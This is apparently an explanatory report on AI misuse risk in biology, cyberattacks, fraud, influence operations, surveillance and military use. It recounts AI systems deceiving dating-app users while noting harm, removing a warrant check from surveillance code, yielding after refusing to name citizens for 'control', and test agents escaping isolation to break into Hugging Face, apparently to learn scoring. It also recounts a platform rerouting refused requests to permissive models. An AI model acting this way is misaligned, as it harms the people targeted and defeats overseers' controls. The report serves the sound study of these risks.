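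SecureBio disputes how much security the need for tacit knowledge provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn basic manual techniques; weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure and recognise common faults; and years only to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills, and note that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

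Degrees are weak evidence on this point because students have teachers and an attacker may not. The Active Site control group, which had neither teachers nor AI, is a better test. More than half of the group learned to grow human cells in eight weeks, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues. But fewer than one in fourteen of the group finished all three core tasks, so skills that people can learn individually can still be a formidable obstacle in combination.

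The argument depends on whether a dangerous project would need only basic skills. People who see tacit knowledge as a barrier expect a real project to run into problems that need an expert's judgement. The failure of Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded sect, to make biological weapons fits that view. No ethical experiment could settle the question directly, because it would have to complete the dangerous project.

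AI could also supply some tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues distinguish muscle memory from expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. A model can plausibly supply that judgement by answering questions about a particular failure. It cannot give a novice muscle memory, though it might tell them what to practise.

### People who already have training

Someone with laboratory experience already has some of the skills that AI cannot provide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts can also spot more of the AI's errors. The laboratory trials described above do not test this idea, because they recruited only novices. METR calls for pilot studies of experts to begin now but expects them to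 be much harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

Anthropic has tested whether AI helps biologists with doctorates write plans. In a 2025 trial of its Claude Opus 4.5 model, those with AI did 1.97 times as well at planning the reconstruction of a virus as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists averaged 0.64 of the available marks with AI and 0.37 without it. Even the best plans were not fully viable. These results suggest that training and AI complement each other in written planning, but neither trial tested laboratory work, which the Active Site novices struggled with.

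### What had changed by late 2026

The developers' own conclusions have become less reassuring over time. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 combined novice trials, red-teaming and benchmarks, and the company could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic was still confident then that its models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, withdraws that assurance for current models because the evidence "is no longer certain".

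Benchmark scores have kept rising since the Active Site trial, but the latest results are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology benchmark but lower on two other biology benchmarks, so SecureBio saw no clear jump. With its safeguards removed, the model could rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them, and some of the rebuilt tools outperformed the originals.

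OpenAI also commissioned a test of how much laboratory work the model could do on its own. In a simulation of a well-equipped automated laboratory, the model had to design experiments on three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes over several simulated weeks of work. This matters for the tacit-knowledge argument because a novice with access to such a laboratory would need little manual skill. But according to OpenAI's account, quoted by Turner, the company has no threshold yet for "concerning uplift" on this test.

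There is much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological weapons. Developers usually treat the two fields as one, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra received a single High rating for biological and chemical capability. However, the headings for the High and Critical tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) mention only biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model specialised for the life sciences, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", all with titles about biology.

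The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues included chemical weapons, but it graded written plans rather than laboratory work. Results from biology trials are a poor substitute for chemical ones. A poison does not multiply as a virus does, so an attacker has to produce and deliver enough of it. Weak evidence of biological uplift should not reassure anybody about chemical weapons, since Aum Shinrikyo was able to make sarin.

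### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Trials show what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to, but cannot show who would use it for dangerous work. Anthropic has published five cases of scientists whose use of its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development. The company believes no other private firm had publicly shared such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

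In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and long-lasting joint pain, better at spreading and at evading immunity. Similar work could help to develop vaccines. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the research at a military institute. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator returned within days and later built a feature that redirected requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. The operator had described the feature as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of its code.

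Another researcher spent weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help identify dangerous natural strains early, but can also show how to create one. Classifiers blocked the researcher from using the stronger models, so the conversations took place on two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

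The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had the more capable Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, on the genes that help orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge would also help someone who wanted to strengthen it. A state-supported researcher compiled an atlas of animal venoms and built a system for optimising their components. The declared goal was to develop painkillers, but some of the molecules act on targets that cause paralysis. The last researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

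Anthropic says it built the classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, so by design they let through most research on new toxins by trained scientists. It concludes that a filter cannot reliably infer a user's purpose in such technical work. It does not present the cases as evidence of imminent biological threats. In a separate 30-day review of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

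The researchers' efforts to hide are the most suspicious feature, but they may also have an innocent explanation. In *Anthropic report*, an article by the physician Céline Gounder (2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz says that disguised accounts could indicate a secret programme or simply scientists who want the best tools for their careers. He notes that all the pathogens are current public health threats and that armed forces, including those of the United States, study infectious diseases to protect their own troops.

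The cases cannot measure uplift either, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. They show that people with training and institutional backing, including some who probably had access to dangerous viruses, will go to considerable trouble to use these models. To judge whether any of the work was part of a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to examine the researchers' publications, the institutions' affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

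## Cyberattacks and the balance between attack and defence

An AI agent can attempt every step of an intrusion because all the work takes place on computers, whereas the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases still needed a laboratory to make anything. The agent can also test a piece of code within seconds or minutes, while a biologist may wait days for cells to grow. Attackers lose little when an attempt fails, and they can practise on their own copy of a program before targeting a victim.

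Testing is easier for the same reason. Evaluators can build a company network out of ordinary software and let a model attack it.

Cyber knowledge is also dual-use in an unusually direct way. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner never intended, and an exploit is code that uses that flaw. Someone who finds a vulnerability can write an exploit or tell the software's maker, who can fix the flaw for every user by issuing a patch. Knowledge of a dangerous virus can help people make a vaccine, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a patch.

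### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually begins with reconnaissance, which means learning what systems the target has and who works there. The intruder then gets in by deceiving an employee, using a stolen password or exploiting a vulnerability. The first computer reached is seldom the final target, so the intruder looks for accounts with broader permissions and moves from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement. Throughout, the intruder tries to stay unnoticed and keep a way back in. The attack ends with theft, a ransom demand or sabotage.

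AI can help at all of these stages. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a spying operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The group used Claude to compile lists of targets, run deceptive email campaigns and keep access to accounts it had taken over. Claude also carried out parts of the intrusions, including stealing passwords and moving through networks, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and the group was particularly interested in military drones. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows.

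The group's agents also checked whether security products detected its malicious software, or malware. If a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, which forced the groups to write new tools. Anthropic argues that automation shifts this burden back to the defenders, "at least in theory". Defences that look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying whole mailboxes, should remain more effective because they don't depend on recognising a particular program.

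### What the records of banned accounts show

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a broader picture of what attackers usually do than one striking case can. It covers 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company chose accounts with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly, and matched those techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how intruders operate.

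Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 account holders, 560 (67.3%) used AI to write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between systems inside a network. But the share of account holders that Anthropic's scoring system rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use for finding accounts inside a network the attacker had already entered rose by 8.9%.

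The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to their skill. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, presumably because the model supplied techniques they had never learned. Anthropic found that the software attackers built around the model to link the stages of an attack was a better sign of danger. A state-sponsored group that it disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques, similar to many medium-risk actors, but received the maximum risk score because Claude did most of the work without human input.

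The sample includes only attackers who were caught, so the percentages are limited evidence about attackers in general. People who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in Anthropic's records. Malware may also be easier to spot than phishing messages, which can look like ordinary business correspondence, so malware's share of all AI-assisted attacks could be lower than 67.3%. Accounts that leave enough detail to study have probably done more than the average banned account.

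The rise from 33% to 56% may have occurred because attackers became more ambitious, the models became more useful to them, or Anthropic became better at detecting complicated operations. Because these figures are shares, they could also rise if fewer minor cases entered the sample. Anthropic says only that the evidence is "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

### The cases of 2026

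Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cyber cases for its September report, so they are unusual. None involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable model families.

In one case, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Its agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown vulnerabilities around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible vulnerabilities in a month. In another, criminals apparently affiliated with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, a lone French-speaking activist attacked political parties and media organisations and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

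Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. As with the biology cases, this is a judgement, not a measurement of uplift. The Russian operators were probably capable before they had AI, and one of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company. The cases are better evidence that AI saves attackers time and labour than that it turns beginners into experts.

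Several of these attackers stole the digital keys that let a company's software use an AI service, which gave them free computing and made their activity look like the company's own. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, but failed.

### Government tests from April to December 2026

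Tests on simulated networks measure what a model can do before criminals use it in a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting a single weakness. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

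The institute also used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. However, the network had weak security and nobody defending it, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

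By May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the computers that control physical equipment, and no model had solved it before. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and estimates how quickly the length of task that the best models complete with 80% reliability is growing, measured in human working time. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

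The doubling times are rough estimates. The tests contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the institute could no longer measure the models' limits. It also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, so the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better security. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and did not plant a route for the models to find. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the institute reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run.

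In a UK cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute running the test had not seen in its earlier ranges.

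OpenAI rates both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support the rating, mainly because of the second condition.

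This result may not hold for a real company. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would get less help from them than the testers did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a configuration error that gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most corporate networks, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search through.

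A separate evaluation suggests that the missing security team matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model succeeded at all of its individual exercises in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws. On exercises in evading detection it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It failed to break into fully hardened targets. Evaluators evidently differ over what "hardened" means, and the UK institute's range may have been easier than Irregular's hardest targets. On this evidence, the models have improved much more at breaking in than at avoiding notice, which leaves an advantage to organisations with good monitoring, though many do not have it.

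The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's advisory body on computer security, nevertheless warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the year's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Finding, exploiting, repairing and installing

Better AI helps both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities, and which side gains depends on how quickly each can act on them. An attacker has to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, while a defender has to write a patch that every organisation using the software must then install. A system is exposed from when the exploit is ready until its owner installs the patch.

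The figures below are invented and describe one flaw in one hospital's software. In the second column, AI makes finding, exploiting and repairing the flaw ten times faster, but the hospital still takes 60 days to install the repair. In the third, the hospital also installs the repair ten times faster.

| Event | Without AI | AI speeds up everything except installation | AI speeds up everything |
|---|---|---|---|
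| Defender finds the flaw | Day 150 | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| Repair is ready | Day 180 | Day 18 | Day 18 |
| Hospital installs the repair | Day 240 | Day 78 | Day 24 |
| Attacker finds the flaw | Day 200 | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Exploit is ready | Day 230 | Day 23 | Day 23 |
| Days of exposure | 10 | 55 | 1 |

Without AI, the defender finds the flaw 50 days before the attacker, which covers most of the time the hospital needs to install the repair. When AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding the flaw, the lead shrinks to five days, but installation takes just as long. The hospital is then exposed for 55 days instead of 10, even though the defender still finds the flaw first and the hospital installs the repair 162 days earlier than before.

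The table assumes that the attacker discovers the flaw independently. Attackers can also wait for defenders to publish a repair, which reveals where the flaw was. If a hospital takes 60 days to install the repair and an attacker needs 30 days to develop an exploit from it, the attacker has 30 days to use the exploit. If AI cuts the development time to three days, the attacker has 57 days. Finding flaws faster doesn't help defenders in this case, because the attacker works from the repair they publish.

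Installing security updates is slow for reasons that better AI models don't automatically remove. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on medical equipment, and a factory may not be able to stop its machines to install one. Some products no longer have a maker that issues updates.

### Whether attackers are ahead

The security engineer Eric Rescorla thinks attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. He argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that defenders often won't be able to check existing software and distribute repairs before attackers find the same flaws with similar tools. Automated search lets an attacker examine more code than any human could, and much software has never been thoroughly checked. Restrictions on commercial models do not solve this, because people can already find and exploit flaws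 with open-weight models. The operators of many critical systems are short of money, and so are the volunteers and small teams who maintain widely used free software.

Rescorla notes that some software maintainers already receive duplicate reports of the same flaw from researchers who use AI. This supports the view that attackers will find what defenders find. But it also suggests that repairs are worthwhile, because if people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws, fixing those flaws removes much of what an attacker would have found.

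The best argument for defenders is that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so if they keep finding and fixing them, they should eventually run out, or at least run out of flaws that anybody can find. Rescorla attributes this argument to Holley of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Rescorla accepts that this may happen one day, but notes that Mozilla had Mythos before attackers did, so its success does not show how defenders fare when both sides have the tool.

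Defenders can also avoid the installation problem by checking new code before they release it, because a flaw removed then never reaches users. More ambitiously, AI could rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common kinds of flaw. Such rewrites used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI recently helped rewrite Bun, a widely used programming tool, in the safer language Rust in less than two weeks. Rescorla warns that engineers can't easily review so much new code and may have to trust that it is secure.

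Rescorla's case seems stronger for existing software that many separate organisations have to update. The defenders' case is more convincing where one company controls both the code and the updates, as with a browser or a cloud service. The balance may therefore shift towards defenders in the best-maintained systems while hospitals and small firms become easier targets.

### A head start for defenders

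AI companies try to shift the balance towards defence by giving defenders their strongest models first. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which it was extending in mid-2026 to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI at first released GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, only to security professionals. OpenAI's later Daybreak programme limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved users.

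The value of a head start for defenders depends on its length. In the hospital example, the attacker is ready on day 23, 55 days before the hospital installs the repair on day 78. Delaying the attacker's access to the same AI by five months would more than cover that gap. But the delay protects the hospital only if someone with early access checks the software it uses and the hospital then installs the repair.

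Open-weight models are one limit on how long the head start can last, because nobody can choose who uses them. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The gap may be wider for the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shortly before the planned release of its weights in July. Kimi K3 captured The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that gave an attacker full control, while the leading models did so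 for 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Although it trailed the leading models, it could already attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once somebody had given it access.

### The Binance theft and the Hugging Face break-in

Two incidents in 2026 differ from the usual picture of an attacker who uses AI to find a flaw. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) gives Binance's account of the theft. In June, an employee who worked on the exchange's digital wallets downloaded a tool the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallet team. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded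 malicious code after interviews with a fictitious company.

On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, thieves emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, and unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the next day, put the frozen assets at about $3 billion, a figure the company later revised to $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

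The hijacked AI belonged to the victim. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), considers this the only novelty and thinks the other steps needed no AI. Fake job interviews are an old trick. An AI developer's misuse safeguards might not have helped much, because requests from an employee's computer to a company's own tool look legitimate. Rescorla recommends that companies assume an AI agent will misbehave and limit the damage it can do, which here would mean restricting which systems the tool could reach.

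The other incident had no human attacker. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI has said that the Astra model, then unreleased, was not involved. California later sued the company over the break-in.

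Misuse requires someone who intends harm. OpenAI deliberately had its agents practise hacking but did not direct them at Hugging Face, so the break-in is closer to misalignment or a mistake. Hugging Face still faced much the same problem as it would have with a human intruder. Checking users' identities or intentions would not have prevented the break-in, but isolating the agents better might have.

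The problem extended beyond one company. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of the institute's own cyber tests, agents used the internet access they had been given to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests in real time.

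## Fraud, political manipulation, surveillance and military use

The thieves who robbed Binance got in by deceiving its staff, and many crimes require only deception. A fraudster has to reach people, hold a believable conversation with them and collect the money. General-purpose AI makes the conversation cheap, fluent in many languages and different for each victim.

### How a bad scam becomes profitable

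A scam is profitable if the average amount it takes from each person contacted is more than the cost of contacting them. In the invented example below, a romance scammer takes $500 from each victim. The scammer can hire someone to chat with the targets or use an AI model, which is cheaper but less convincing.

| Invented case | Hired writer | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person contacted | $6.00 | $0.30 |
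| Share of people who pay | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 |
| Average takings per person contacted | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| Profit per person contacted | –$3.50 | $0.70 |
| Share who must pay for the scam to break even | 1 in 83 | 1 in 1,667 |

The AI model fools fewer than half as many people as the writer, but it makes an otherwise unprofitable scam profitable. If the scammer contacts 100,000 people, 200 of them lose $500 each and the scammer keeps $70,000. Anthropic describes the same economics in cybercrime in its September 2026 report, where automation cuts attackers' costs and leaves the potential payoffs largely unchanged.

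The conversation is only part of a scam's cost. If the scammer also had to spend $1 to reach each person, the AI version would lose 30 cents per person. Phone companies, banks and app stores can make some scams unprofitable by raising such costs, even if they can't detect the AI.

Anthropic found that a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people, and users paid to keep chatting. The studio hired people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine.

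Each exchange looked like ordinary role play, so Claude stayed in character in effectively all those Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but still replied in character. Anthropic gives no figure for what the users lost.

### Fakes and the missing statistics

People are bad at recognising AI-generated text and voices. In studies that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, participants mistook an AI model for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute text conversation, and mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to spot. Known victims of impersonation include executives who authorised transfers of millions and people who sent smaller sums to a fraudster posing as a relative.

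Fake sexual images can do harm even if nobody believes them. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, and most apps that "undress" people in photographs explicitly target women. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The survey is better evidence of how many people are victims than a count of videos or complaints, but it misses those who don't know that such images of them exist.

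Nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted fraud or blackmail. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents. The number of incidents recorded each month in the OECD's database has risen a lot since 2021, but this could reflect more crime, more press interest or both. Many victims and companies keep quiet out of embarrassment. Even a complete count of AI-assisted frauds would not show how many would have happened without AI.

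### Persuasion in experiments and in public

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, have them read an AI-written text or talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. Bengio and colleagues review a study of 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda. In another study, of 25,982 participants, AI-written texts on policy issues moved opinion by 9 points and human-written texts by 8.

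Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. One study found a gain of about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. The evidence that personalising messages makes them more persuasive is weaker than the level of concern suggests. Some studies find that it adds about 3 points, and others find little or no effect.

These results may not carry over to elections. Participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, often hear only one side and face no consequences if they are persuaded of something false. A propagandist must first get people's attention, which often costs more than writing the message. Investigations by AI companies have found little evidence that people widely shared the output of AI-powered influence operations. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, although this is probably an underestimate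 because AI-written text is hard to recognise.

A single well-timed fake might still matter in a close race. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes an audio clip that appeared just before Slovakia's 2023 election, when parties were not supposed to discuss the campaign in the media. In the clip, a pro-European candidate seemed to be planning electoral fraud. He denied it was genuine and later lost to a Russia-friendly rival. Researchers still debate whether the clip affected the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved.

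Boulanin and colleagues also asked a small group of experts to rate their concern about several kinds of AI misuse from 0 to 5. For political uses such as deception and surveillance, 14 of 15 gave the top score, compared with 9 of 15 for cyberattacks and 1 of 14 for physical attacks. The measured effects of AI propaganda on the public are small so far, but the experts may be right to worry about surveillance, which does not depend on persuading anyone.

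### Influence operations seen from the inside

Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations that used Claude. A French advertising agency filled about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake accounts promoted the articles, but most of the ones Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake accounts and voter profiles for all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's content spread to genuine communities.

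The operations that reached the public already had an outlet. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for daily broadcast on a local FM station. Anthropic rates this operation four on a six-step scale of reach. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score journalists' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

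The number of people an operation reaches is a poor measure of its harm when it targets only a few. One network, which Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent copy a real activist's style from about 8,400 of his posts and then hold political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know this. The network also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, some with arrest histories. Anthropic rates this operation at only two, but the profiles could endanger the people in them if the authorities obtained a copy.

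Anthropic often catches these operations while their creators are still preparing them, and it cannot track the content after publication. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect early bans.

### Surveillance with fewer people

Surveillance has traditionally required a lot of labour, and AI reduces that too. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts. A single office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, on targets including Catholic cardinals and Tibetan Buddhists. In another case, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach possible informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

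The largest system was in Mali. One consultant, probably working for the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The platform runs its AI models on local computers, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work with Claude but not the surveillance.

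Refusals worked unevenly in these cases. Claude refused when two linked Iranian units openly asked for profiling or propaganda. One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. But Claude helped build many of their tools, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer timetable and collected users' identities. Requests for surveillance software can look much like other programming requests.

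Anthropic does not report what happened to the people under surveillance. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but Anthropic does not connect any of these cases to the platform.

### When the state is the user

Many safeguards against criminals depend on a government that wants to stop them. A company can report a fraudster to the police, but reporting a police unit to the government that employs it is unlikely to help. An identity check would not stop a police officer either, because it only confirms who the user is.

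The officer may also be acting within national law. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user it describes as a Chinese police academic asked for a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". This might not break any Chinese law, but it could still seriously harm those ten people.

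Anthropic banned the accounts because they broke its usage policy, which prohibits surveillance without consent. A company can enforce such a policy only on its own service. A state can switch to another supplier or run an open-weight model itself, and a powerful customer may be able to negotiate different terms.

SIPRI's study is less helpful on military use than on other kinds of misuse because Boulanin and colleagues, like Google DeepMind's researchers, count a use as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent. Their definition covers the military use of DJI's drones, which both states and armed groups have flown in many conflicts, above all in Ukraine, although the company opposes any military use of its products. It excludes cases where a government buys AI for war from a willing company.

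Their main remedy is "responsible innovation", in which developers try to foresee harmful uses and design against them. They accept that companies will not do this consistently unless governments set common minimum standards. This is a sensible approach to harms that governments want to prevent, but it offers less protection against harmful uses by governments themselves.

People outside government also use civilian AI for weapons. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. A test launch apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. A team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to design software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Both groups already had hardware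 and relevant expertise, so Claude mainly did work that would otherwise have required software engineers.

### Maven in the Iran war

The US military uses AI for targeting, with its suppliers' cooperation. Its main system is Maven, a command and intelligence platform made by the software company Palantir. According to Airwars, a US official first said publicly in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for particular strikes.

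Maven had a large role in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose account appears in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed a plan of attack, including which munitions to use.

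O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Maven software helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. These figures show the pace of the campaign, but not how many targets the software suggested or how long anyone spent checking each one.

General-purpose models seem to have contributed as well. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* that the US government acknowledged in a court case that it had used AI from Elon Musk's company to enable strikes.

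### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. President Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026).

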